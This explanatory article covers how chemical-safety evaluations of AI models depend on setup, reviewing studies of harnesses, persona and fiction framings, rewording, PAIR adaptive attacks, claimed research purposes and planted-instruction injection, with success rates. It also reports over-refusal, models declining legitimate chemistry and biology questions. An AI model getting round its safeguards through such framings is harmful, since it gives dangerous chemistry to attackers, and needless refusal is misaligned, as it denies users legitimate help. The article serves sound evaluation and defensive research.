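# How the test setup changes what a chemical-safety evaluation of an AI model reports

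## What does a chemical-safety evaluation measure?

A chemical-safety evaluation measures how much an AI language model helps with dangerous chemistry, such as making a toxic substance or making an existing one more harmful. AI developers, universities and government institutes run these tests. Typically, an evaluator sends the model a fixed set of questions or requests, and a person or a second model grades the answers. The published result is often a single percentage, which depends on the wording of the requests, the software around the model, the number of tries and the grading rule, as well as on the model itself.

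Evaluators use the name "chemical-safety evaluation" for two different exercises. A capability evaluation tests whether a model has the relevant chemistry knowledge and can apply it to a problem when it attempts the task. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the model, or the product around it, withholds harmful help. The evaluator poses as someone who should not get an answer and checks whether the model's refusal training, the filters and any other protections work.

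Capability and safeguard evaluations can easily give different results for the same model. A model that knows almost no chemistry will pass many safeguard evaluations without having any safeguards, because its answers are wrong, while a model with expert knowledge may pass the same evaluations by refusing to answer. A refusal is the result the developer wants in a safeguard evaluation, but in a capability evaluation it is closer to a missing data point, because the evaluator can't see what the model knows.

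In its explainer on AI safety evaluations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also asks whether the model's information would make any difference to a malicious person. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Most chemical-safety scores don't measure uplift. They are what CSET calls proxies, because nobody carries out an attack to test the real outcome.

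### Refusals, harmful answers and useless answers

Suppose an evaluator sends ten harmful requests to a model, once each. The model declines two. Five of its answers are useless because the chemistry is wrong or the text is too vague to act on. The judge (the person or model that grades the answers) rates the other three as harmful.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model explicitly declines, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get an answer the judge rates as harmful, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. Researchers use the word "attack" even when the request contains no trick. The remaining 50% are useless answers, which count towards neither rate.

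The refusal rate therefore cannot be calculated from the attack success rate (ASR) alone, or the ASR from the refusal rate. If a model refuses 20% of requests, gives harmful help on 30%, and gets the chemistry wrong on the other 50%, a reader who sees only the refusal rate could wrongly infer that it gave harmful help 80% of the time, and one who sees only the ASR could wrongly credit the safeguards with stopping 70% of requests. Partly for this reason, Lee, Sriram and Erichson report refusals alongside ASR in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026). They warn that technical mistakes are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve.

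None of the ten requests can reveal over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. To measure over-refusal, an evaluator needs a separate set of harmless questions, preferably ones that share vocabulary with the dangerous set.

### The main families of test

Knowledge questions, a form of capability evaluation, are the simplest to score. The evaluator gives the model exam-style questions and reports its accuracy. A widely used example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test covering biology, chemistry and computer security. DualChem, which tests what models know about dual-use chemistry, has a similar purpose. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOSBENCH* that the WMDP questions are harmless by design, so a model has no reason to refuse them and its score cannot directly measure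 how well the model is protected.

Sets of harmful requests come closer to a safeguard evaluation, although several also test knowledge. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an early set for chemistry, combines about 1,700 chemicals with more than 500 question templates to produce over 30,000 items in three tasks: judging a chemical's properties, judging whether a use of it is acceptable, and describing how to make it. The first two tasks are scored for correctness. Answers to the synthesis task are scored separately for quality and safety, and refusals are detected by searching for typical phrases. The models of the time, up to GPT-4o, did little better than guessing on properties and uses. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but scoring refusal, safety and quality separately remains useful.

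SOSBench is smaller, with 3,000 requests, all of them harmful and 500 of them about chemistry. Jiang and colleagues started with substances that official hazard standards put in the highest category, looked up technical synonyms so that a model needs some chemistry to recognise them, and had a language model write varied requests around each term. They dropped a term if none of its requests got a harmful answer from any of three small models with weak safeguards. Their score, the policy violation rate, closely resembles ASR. It is the share of requests for which a GPT-5 judge classifies the answer as breaking a written usage policy. Across 26 general-purpose models, mostly from 2025, the rate for chemistry ranged from 10.8% to 90.4%.

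SafeSciBench has both kinds of question in one collection. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSci*, gathered about 250,000 items in seven scientific fields and divided them into safety knowledge, where they want a correct answer, and safety risk, where they want a refusal. They also counted how often models declined the knowledge questions, which gives an over-refusal rate. The chemistry results for five of their 24 models show how far these measures can come apart:

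| Model | Correct answers to safety-knowledge questions | Harmful requests declined | Knowledge questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84% | 92% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 68% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57% | 26% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | 56% | 78% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher on knowledge than Grok 4.1 and declined far less often. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on both knowledge and refusing harmful requests, but it also refused the most legitimate chemistry questions of any model in the study. In biology, over-refusal was severe enough to lower the knowledge score. Grok 4.1 declined 89% of the biology knowledge questions, so its 9% accuracy is a poor measure of how much biology it has learned.

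The middle column needs careful reading because Zhu and colleagues score harmful requests by refusal alone, so a useless answer counts against the model as much as a dangerous one. When Lee and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 fifty chemistry requests from SafeSciBench, with three tries at each, the model gave a harmful answer to only 2% of them. This does not contradict the 16% refusal rate. Many answers may have been neither refusals nor harmful, or those fifty requests may have drawn more refusals than the wider set. The samples and settings differ too much to subtract one rate from the other.

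Zhu and colleagues also admit that the line between knowledge and risk is partly a matter of opinion. Their working rule is that a model should answer if the information is on public websites or in public datasets, but the scientists they consulted disagreed considerably about particular questions.

A newer set replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a graded one. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, wrote 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless look-alikes across 12 disciplines, and score each answer to a hazardous question as

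S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5; R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not; E, from 1 to 4, is how usable the answer is; and N, also from 1 to 4, is how much it adds to what is publicly available. For a question of severity 4, a refusal scores 0, an answer with the lowest marks scores 4 × 2/8 = 1, and an answer with the highest marks scores 4. So a useless answer still counts for something here, whereas in an ASR it counts for nothing.

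*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, contains 500 adversarial prompts, written by experienced testers to get around a model's safeguards. Each is paired with an innocent prompt on a similar subject. For each adversarial prompt, the writers also drew up four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain. Three judge models answer each question, and the harm score is the percentage of questions that get a majority "yes", so two out of five gives a score of 40. The average risk score is the average harm score over all adversarial prompts, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of innocent prompts that the model declines.

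The twins matter because a model with a low risk score may also decline many innocent prompts. In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, but declined 21.8% of the innocent prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 had a risk score of 78.1 and declined 0.6%. Both models are now old, and Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the public ones, includes risk scores as low as 8.2. A follow-up, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), applies the same pairing to 1,235 tasks in English and Korean.

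"Chemistry" means different things in these sets. In SOSBench it mostly means explosive and highly flammable materials. The fifty SafeSciBench requests that Lee and colleagues used concern properties such as toxicity and corrosiveness. FORTRESS has a separate category for explosives and only 37 chemical prompts in its public set, so its headline score mainly reflects other subjects. A model could therefore improve on one of these tests and get worse on another without the results contradicting each other.

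Some tests concern laboratory accidents rather than deliberate misuse. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) uses "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for malicious use. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) covers accidents, with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios about laboratory hazards. The danger in this kind of test is that the model gives a wrong answer, and refusing to answer doesn't protect anyone.

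### How elicitation raises the score

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw a behaviour or capability out of a model, including prompting, adding tools, retrying, and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). More elicitation tends to raise the measured danger in both capability evaluations, where it removes errors, and safeguard evaluations, where it removes refusals. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o a web search tool and had it reason step by step, and its performance on their chemistry questions improved. The share of unsafe answers also rose when they reworded their synthesis requests, though the rewording gave the model no new knowledge.

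In the example of the ten requests, better tools might turn all five useless answers into harmful ones, raising the ASR from 30% to 80% while the refusal rate stayed at 20%. Cleverer wording might instead turn both refusals into harmful answers, raising the ASR to 50% and reducing the refusal rate to zero. A developer would respond differently to each change, but the ASR alone does not show which has happened.

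The two effects can also work against each other. Han and colleagues found that rewording requests tended to lower the quality of the answers, so disguising a request may get the model to answer but make the answer worse. More elaborate software around the model can also lower the score. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, some scientific agents gave fewer harmful answers than the same model on its own.

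### The parts of a test setup

A choice can change the result at eight points between the evaluator's list of requests and the final score. These points appear here roughly in the order a request reaches them.

1. The model version is the exact release, together with settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Jiang and colleagues found a policy violation rate in chemistry of 30.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning off, and 10.8% with it on.

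2. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a developer or a customer places ahead of the user's text. It may describe the model's job, its permitted subjects or its tone, and the user usually does not see it.

3. The request wording is the text of the request itself. A direct request is a harmful request in its original form, with no disguise or adversarial framing. A prompting condition is one fixed way of presenting the same set of requests, so that an evaluator can compare, say, fifty direct requests with the same fifty after rewording.

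4. Turns are the exchanges in a conversation. FORTRESS allows a single turn, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss weaknesses which only appear in longer conversations. An adaptive attack, an automated search that revises a request in the light of the model's earlier replies, needs several attempts.

5. Tools and harness are what turn a language model into an agent. Tools include web search, chemical databases and specialised software. The harness is the instructions and software around the model that manage its context, its tools and its successive calls. The base model is the language model on its own, without a harness. Adding a harness usually leaves the model's internal parameters untouched, so the "agent" and the "model" may be the same network in different surroundings.

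6. Sampling and retries cover how the model generates its answer and how many chances it gets. Temperature is a setting for randomness: Zhu and colleagues set it to 0 for repeatable answers, while Lee and colleagues used 0.6 and took three answers per request. With several answers an evaluator can report pass@k, the share of requests for which at least one of k sampled answers counts as a success. Length limits belong here too. Jiang and colleagues allowed 512 tokens (word fragments) for models without a reasoning mode and 5,120 for those with one, and a tight limit may cut off an answer before it becomes useful.

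7. External filters are separate programs that block harmful text. An input filter screens the request before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the answer before the user does. An evaluator who downloads a model and runs it privately may be testing it without the filters that protect the commercial product.

8. The judge decides whether the answer is harmful. Early tests often searched for words such as "sorry", a method that fails, as Knight and colleagues note, when a model apologises in its first paragraph and complies in its second. The evaluator must also decide what the judge sees. Jiang and colleagues included the model's visible reasoning as well as its final answer, so a model could fail on the strength of its reasoning alone.

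The sensible choice for each part of the setup depends on the evaluation's purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has good reason to switch the filters off, supply tools and allow many tries, because anything that holds the model back also hides its capability. Testing whether a product is protected requires keeping the filters on and using the same harness as customers. Lee and colleagues recommend testing scientific agents in the form people will use, and repeating the test whenever the base model, the system instructions, the tools or the software that coordinates them change.

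## What happens when the same model gets the same chemistry requests in different setups?

In October 2026 Lee and colleagues published an experiment that kept the model and the requests the same and changed the setup. They sent fifty harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, each on its own and inside five scientific harnesses, under four prompting conditions. One of the models, GPT-5.2, gave harmful help on between 2% and 76% of the requests, depending on the setup.

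### How the experiment worked

The requests come from Zhu and colleagues' SafeSciBench collection. Each asks for a chemical change that would make a particular compound more harmful. Lee and colleagues chose this type of request because the harmful intent is plain and a real answer takes some knowledge of chemistry, which helps a judge tell it from an empty one.

The models are GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna. The harnesses are research software that other groups wrote for scientists. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent connect a language model to chemistry tools, and Biomni is an agent for biomedical research. DrugAgent divides the programming work of drug discovery among several agents. STELLA also uses several agents, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it "self-evolving" because it keeps adding to its own library of reasoning templates.

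Each model, with and without each harness, received the fifty requests in four forms:

- **Direct:** the request as written.
- **Persona:** the request framed with a scientific role, with the harmful intent left in.
- **Fixed rewording:** one recipe for rephrasing, already published by other researchers, which treats all fifty requests in the same way.
- **Adaptive:** an adaptive attack called PAIR.

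For the first three forms, Lee and colleagues collected three answers to each request and reported pass@3. For the adaptive attack, they ran one search per request, judged its top three attempts, and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The three judges were all GPT-5.5 with different instructions. Two gave yes-or-no verdicts, and one scored answers on a five-point scale. All 10,800 single-turn answers and 1,200 adaptive searches used the same fifty requests.

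### The models on their own

Without any harness, the attack success rates (ASR) were:

| Base model | Direct | Persona | Fixed rewording | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 12% | 16% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 20% | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 18% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 4% | 16% | 2% |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to more requests as the methods became more sophisticated, from 1 of the 50 to 28. The other three models do not follow this pattern. The fixed rewording got harmful answers from GPT-5.5 on 13 requests, and the adaptive attack on only one. An evaluator who ran only the adaptive attack, assuming it was the hardest test, would have reported a rate of 2% and missed at least 12 requests on which the much simpler method worked.

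Lee and colleagues do not explain this result. One plausible reason is that an adaptive search has little to build on when the model keeps giving the same flat refusal. A search that starts in an unpromising direction may also never reach the wording that a fixed recipe supplies at once. The result may also have been bad luck, since there was only one search per request.

The models' ranking also changes with the condition. GPT-5.2 has the lowest rate of the four under direct requests and the highest, by a wide margin, under the adaptive attack. GPT-5.5 has the highest rate under the persona condition and ties for the lowest under the adaptive attack.

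Some of this reordering is noise. The direct rates represent only one, two, five and two harmful answers out of fifty requests. If the requests were a random sample, a standard 95% interval around one in fifty would run from about 0.4% to 10.5%, which includes all four direct rates, so the direct rates are too imprecise to rank the models. Under the adaptive attack, the interval around GPT-5.2's 28 in fifty runs from about 42% to 69%, and the other three models' rates are far outside it, so its fall to last place is not due to which requests were in the set.

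Higher-effort tests did not always find everything that lower-effort tests found. For GPT-5.2, the adaptive attack found far more than any other method, while for GPT-6-Luna the fixed rewording was the only condition to exceed 4%. Each method seems to find its own kind of weakness. For someone who can try all four, the success rate is at least the highest figure in the model's row, and it could be higher because different methods may succeed on different requests.

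### Subtracting a matched baseline

To isolate the effect of a harness, Lee and colleagues subtract the base model's rate from the rate of the same model inside the harness:

ΔASR = ASR(harness) − ASR(base)

Both terms use the same model, the same fifty requests and the same prompting condition, so ASR(base) is a matched baseline. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 56% of the requests as a base model and 76% inside ChemToolAgent, so the harness added 20 points. Comparing that 76% with the base model's 2% on direct requests would wrongly attribute 74 points to the harness, when 54 of them come from the attack.

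However, ΔASR can't replace the attack success rates it is calculated from. Under the adaptive attack, the rate was 58% for GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent and 56% for GPT-5.5 in Biomni, so the two products look about equally unsafe. Their ΔASR values are +2 and +54, because GPT-5.2 was almost as easy to attack without the harness, while nearly every attack on GPT-5.5 alone failed.

### Direct requests inside a harness

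The direct condition gives the cleanest comparison because the evaluator makes each request without disguising it. The table gives the absolute rates at pass@3.

| Direct requests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
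| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Some scientific software weakens GPT-5.2's safeguards, but not all of it does. The model went from one harmful answer in 50 to 10 in ChemToolAgent, 12 in Biomni and 36 in DrugAgent, but stayed at one in STELLA. The DrugAgent increase is the largest in the experiment, at 70 percentage points using pass@3, and is still 49 points when the three runs are averaged.

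The increase with DrugAgent also shrinks from one model to the next, from 70 points for GPT-5.2 to 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and zero for GPT-6-Luna. On its own, GPT-6-Luna explicitly declined fewer than half of the direct requests, so something other than refusal accounts for many of its harmless results. The smaller increases therefore don't by themselves show that OpenAI's later models hold on to their refusals better.

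### The adaptive attack inside a harness

Under the adaptive attack the pattern is different:

| Adaptive attack | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |

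The difference was striking for GPT-5.5. The attack failed on 49 of the 50 requests against the base model, but succeeded on between 19 and 30 of them in each harness. GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna showed smaller increases.

STELLA looked safe under direct requests. With GPT-5.5 inside it, its direct rate was 4%, the same as the base model's, but its adaptive rate was 54%. An evaluator who tested STELLA only with direct requests would have missed the higher rate.

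DrugAgent showed the opposite pattern. It had the highest rates under direct requests for the three earlier models, but under the adaptive attack it had the lowest rate of the five harnesses for every model except GPT-5.2. For two models, its rate was lower under the attack than under direct requests: 58% compared with 72% for GPT-5.2, and 38% compared with 50% for GPT-5.5.

### Where a harness lowered the rate

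Five harnesses, four models and four conditions give 80 matched comparisons. ASR rose in 54 of them, fell in 15 and did not change in 11.

Six of the decreases occurred with CACTUS. Under the fixed rewording, it lowered the rate for all four models, by 14, 10, 10 and 6 points, and under the adaptive attack it lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 56% to 36%. ChemToolAgent lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's rate under the fixed rewording from 36% to 20%. A harness places its own instructions and processing between the user's text and the model, which may weaken an attack that depends on exact phrasing, but Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation.

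Decreases may be more common than the count suggests. The base models scored between 2% and 10% under direct requests, so their scores had little room to fall. Most of the sizeable decreases are in the fixed-rewording column, where the baselines were between 16% and 36%.

Many of the 80 differences are too small to interpret. Both systems answer the same fifty requests, so each difference can be tested by counting how many requests switched from harmless to harmful and how many switched back. On the usual exact test for paired results (McNemar's), significance at the 5% level requires at least six requests, or 12 percentage points, to switch in one direction with none switching back. Of the 80 differences, 34 meet that minimum, 31 of them increases and three decreases. Just over half of the increases come from the adaptive attack.

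Lee and colleagues summarise the experiment with a chart that shows the largest of the four differences for each pairing of model and harness. That choice favours whichever condition the base model happened to do well in. Their published rates also allow a stricter comparison, between the highest rates each system reached under any condition. GPT-5.5 reached 26% on its own and between 52% and 60% in the five harnesses, so the increase is 26 to 34 points rather than up to 58. Across all twenty pairings, the largest increase falls from 70 points to 34. GPT-5.6-Luna shows no increase in DrugAgent, and GPT-5.2's highest rate is 20 points lower in CACTUS than on its own. The harness still raised the highest rate in the other 18 pairings, though in five of those the difference is five requests or fewer.

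The right comparison depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. For a person who types a dangerous question and accepts whatever comes back, putting GPT-5.2 into DrugAgent raised the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 72%. A skilled attacker could already get a harmful answer from GPT-5.2 alone 56% of the time, so DrugAgent raised that attacker's chance by 16 percentage points.

### What might cause the change

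One natural guess is that a harness makes the model better at science, so that more of its answers to harmful requests come out usable. Lee and colleagues checked this with fifty questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For GPT-5.2 the results were:

| Setup | GPQA accuracy | ASR, direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 68% | 20% |
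| Biomni | 70% | 24% |
| STELLA | 76% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 28% | 72% |

STELLA increased accuracy the most and did not change harmful answers, while DrugAgent sharply reduced accuracy and increased harmful answers the most. General scientific ability, as measured by GPQA, does not explain the ASR. However, GPQA measures how well the system answers exam questions, and a harness might improve a model's practical chemistry without changing its GPQA score, for example by giving it a tool that checks a structure.

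DrugAgent's 28% is oddly low, since GPQA questions normally offer four options and guessing would score about 25%. DrugAgent also scored below the base model for GPT-5.5 (78% against 88%) and GPT-5.6-Luna (48% against 78%). DrugAgent is software for writing drug-discovery code, so it may just handle exam questions badly. But if it makes the model worse at science in general, some of the 36 answers that the judges counted as harmful may contain chemistry that would not work.

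Weaker refusals are the other obvious possible explanation, and they fit DrugAgent better, since GPT-5.2 explicitly declined about 99% of direct requests on its own and 19% inside that harness. But that wouldn't explain why a harness makes the model stop refusing.

To look for the responsible part, Lee and colleagues ran ablations, which means that they switched off components of a harness and repeated the test. They did this with STELLA and Biomni, under the adaptive attack, for two models:

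| Configuration | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no harness | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
| STELLA without external tools | 52% | 28% |
| STELLA without memory | 56% | 34% |
| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
| Biomni without tools | 60% | 22% |

Removing a component never changed the rate by more than six percentage points, or three requests, and the rate went up as often as it went down. Every stripped-down version still had a far higher rate than the base model, so the attack does not seem to need the external tools or the memory. The higher rate could come from the system instructions, the extra context, the repeated calls to the model or the software that coordinates them, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

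Lee and colleagues explain that a cleaner ablation is difficult because the components of a harness depend on each other. STELLA, for example, uses its code interpreter to produce the final answer, so the researchers had to leave the interpreter on even when they turned off the external tools. Removing a component can break the workflow, and rewriting the instructions to work without it creates a different system.

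A simpler experiment, which might explain more, would be to give the base model only the harness's standing instructions. If most of the increase still appeared, the instructions would be the likely cause. It would also help to run ablations on DrugAgent with direct requests. STELLA and Biomni barely changed the direct rates of these two models, apart from a ten-point rise for GPT-5.5 in Biomni, so the existing ablations do very little to explain why DrugAgent had such a large effect on direct requests.

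### How far the numbers can be trusted

The fifty requests all come from one benchmark and are of one type. Zhu and colleagues generated more than 90% of that benchmark by inserting names and properties into templates. Fifty versions of one question about different compounds give less information than fifty different questions would, so the intervals above are, if anything, too narrow.

These requests are also not typical of their source, SafeSciBench. GPT-5.2 on its own declined nearly all of them, but only 16% of the benchmark's wider set of harmful chemistry requests. That set covers five kinds of task, and requests to increase a compound's toxicity make up only about a fifth of it, which probably explains much of the gap. Requests that a model nearly always refuses are useful for detecting whether a harness makes it refuse less often, but they can't show how the harness affects its responses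 to the many requests it would have answered anyway.

The adaptive results come from a single search per request in each configuration, because repeating the searches would have cost too much. Results can vary a lot between runs. When Lee and colleagues ran the fixed rewording three times on GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, the rates were 50%, 30% and 26%. The 2% baseline for GPT-5.5 matters most because all five of that model's adaptive differences are measured against it. If that run went unusually badly for the attacker, all five differences are too large, but they would probably not disappear. Even with a baseline of 26%, the rate that the fixed rewording achieved, the harnesses would add between 12 and 34 points.

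Lee and colleagues report a temperature of 0.6 for the single-turn answers, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested the same GPT-5.2, reports that the model does not let the user set the temperature. The two studies may have used different modes of the model, or the 0.6 setting may have had no effect. If the base model and the harnesses ran with different settings, part of the difference between their results would not be due to the harness.

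The grading is a more serious weakness. All three judges were GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. Subtracting the baseline removes a judge's bias only if the bias affects baseline and harness answers equally. Harness answers may be longer or include tool output, and a judge biased toward such answers would inflate ΔASR.

No chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct, and Lee and colleagues leave expert assessment to future work. Li and colleagues give some reason to think it would change the numbers. They asked three doctoral researchers to grade answers to 173 hazardous science questions, and each answer took about an hour and a half. When the experts gave one overall score for harm, they agreed only moderately, at 0.57 on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.81 when they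 scored only how usable an answer was. A plain AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts' usability scores at only 0.55 on a similar scale. GPT-5.5 may be a better judge, but nobody has tested it on these answers.

The largest effects remain despite these problems, because a biased judge or an unlucky sample is unlikely to explain the difference between one harmful answer and 36 on identical requests. The exact sizes of the effects and the ordering of the harnesses are much less certain.

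### Related experiments

The study is very new, and no replication or published reply seems to have appeared. The nearest comparison is Gringras's experiment, which also tests the same models on the same items with and without extra software, though not on chemistry. His four benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. He registered the design in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models. He queried the models directly and through three simple scaffolds, which are much the same as harnesses. The first lets the model reason in steps and use a few basic tools. The second has another copy of the model criticise the answer. The third, known as map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model work on each separately and combines the results.

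The first two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, and he traced much of this drop to how the scaffold split up questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and splitting a question usually removed the answer options, so the model was working on a different question from the one in the benchmark. In a separate test without a scaffold, presenting identical items as open questions instead of multiple-choice ones moved the scores by about 5 to 20 points in some benchmarks.

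These averages are far smaller than the changes that Lee and colleagues report, but the two experiments differ too much for the results to contradict each other. Gringras built his own generic scaffolds, and a model has no reason to refuse most of his questions. His results do support the finding that the effect depends on the combination of model and software. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, so an average over the two would have shown almost no effect. The missing answer options are also a warning for chemistry evaluations, because a harness that rewrites a request before the model sees it may be changing the test as well as the model's behaviour.

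Li and colleagues found that deep research agents (systems that search the web and write long reports) scored 32.3% higher on their harm measure than ordinary language models. This is consistent with the harness results, but it compares two groups of systems rather than the same model in two setups, so the agents' underlying models may account for some of the gap.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, come closer to a controlled comparison, although they study a different danger. In their 128 test cases the user asks for something harmless, and the attack is an instruction that somebody has planted in a file, a web page or another item that the agent handles along the way. Their attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent ends up doing what the planted instruction wanted. They ran four models in each of three general-purpose harnesses:

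| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 had the lowest attack success rate of the four models in Nanobot and the second highest in OpenClaw, where the same attacks succeeded more than four times as often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in OpenClaw than in Hermes, whereas MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2 did worse. The ranking of models therefore depends on the harness, much as it depended on the prompting condition in the chemistry experiment. Bai and colleagues did not include a base model without a harness, which would have been difficult because the attacks arrive through files and tools. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether Nanobot lowers GLM-5.2's attack success rate or OpenClaw raises it.

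## Which features of the setup change whether a model refuses?

A harness changes many things at once, so Lee and colleagues could not say which change weakened the models' refusals. Other researchers have varied narrower features, such as the wording of a request, the purpose the user gives for it, or the length of the conversation. Few tested chemistry alone; most pooled it with biological, nuclear or terrorist threats, and some left it out. Their results are therefore better evidence that a feature affects refusals than of how much it affects them for chemical requests.

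### The wording of the request

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) gave ten commercial models 200 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They worded each request three ways: directly, with the text disguised to get past a filter for dangerous words, and inside an elaborate story. Human raters judged whether each answer was safe.

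The median attack success rate (ASR) across the ten models was 33.8% for direct requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for the fiction. Mistral Small's ASR was at least 89% under every wording, so rewording could raise it very little, while Claude Opus 4's stayed between 2% and 28%. Some models between these two changed much more. The fiction raised GPT-4.1's ASR from 27% to 84% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 17% to 86%.

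Kumar and colleagues also applied the three wordings to 180 of FORTRESS's adversarial prompts. The median was 60.3% before rewording and 81.1% with the fictional wording. The fictional wording therefore added 21 points for adversarial prompts, compared with 52 for plain requests, so a figure for the effect of rewording means little without a description of the original requests.

Fifty of the 200 requests were about chemistry, which had the highest median attack success rate, 71.3%, compared with 55.1% for nuclear weapons. Kumar and colleagues give the 71.3% for chemistry as a whole, and the 33.8% and 86.0% pool all four subjects, so these figures don't show how much the rewording raised the rate for chemistry alone.

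Their explanation is that the models match superficial patterns, much like a keyword filter, and do not understand that a request is harmful. This is a conjecture, because they looked only at the answers and did not test what the models were responding to. Their results also fit it rather badly. If the models mainly reacted to dangerous words, hiding the words should have worked best, but it raised the median by only 18 points. Disguised text may be harder for a model to read, which would have held that figure down. Alternatively, the models may recognise the subject but treat a request inside a story as less serious, though nobody tested that either.

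The fiction also doubled the success rate on FORTRESS's harmless prompts, where there should be little harmful help to give. This raises a doubt about the grading. Perhaps the story led the models to add unrequested risky material, or perhaps the raters were stricter with answers presented as part of a story. If the raters were stricter, part of the 52-point increase comes from the grading. All five authors also work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security testing.

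These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, requests to make a dangerous material more dangerous succeeded more often than any other type, at 92.9%. Lee and colleagues used much the same type of chemistry request, and without a harness, none of the four newer OpenAI models exceeded 10% when asked directly or 36% after the fixed rewording. Wording still makes a difference, but the rates start much lower.

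For some recent models, ordinary rephrasing makes almost no difference. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) altered 97 harmful prompts about self-harm, violence and discrimination in seven ways to produce 1,836 variants. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of the originals. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to refuse the original but comply with a variant. When the researchers read those cases, they confirmed only 19, or about one for every hundred variants. In the others, either the variant had lost the original's harmful meaning or the model had not really complied.

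This experiment included no chemistry, and the researchers produced the variants without looking at the models' replies, so it doesn't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. It does show that small changes in phrasing rarely change these two models' behaviour, and that evaluators can easily overestimate sensitivity to wording, because rewording a request may change what is being requested.

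### The stated purpose

An evaluator can also keep the request the same and change what the user claims to be doing. In October 2026 The National reported on a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The organisation put 627 requests for information that somebody planning an attack would need to 134 models. The models gave a usable answer in just under 2% of cases when users said they were terrorists planning an atrocity, and in 16.9% of cases, 8.9 times as often, when users said they were safety researchers.

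The difference between these two figures may have arisen because the word "researcher" made the models more willing to comply, because the word "terrorist" made them less willing, or both. A third condition, in which the user gives no purpose, would separate the two effects. In a pilot earlier in 2026, Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and found that they were more likely to comply with an identical request when it was presented as research, so the researcher label probably explains some of the difference.

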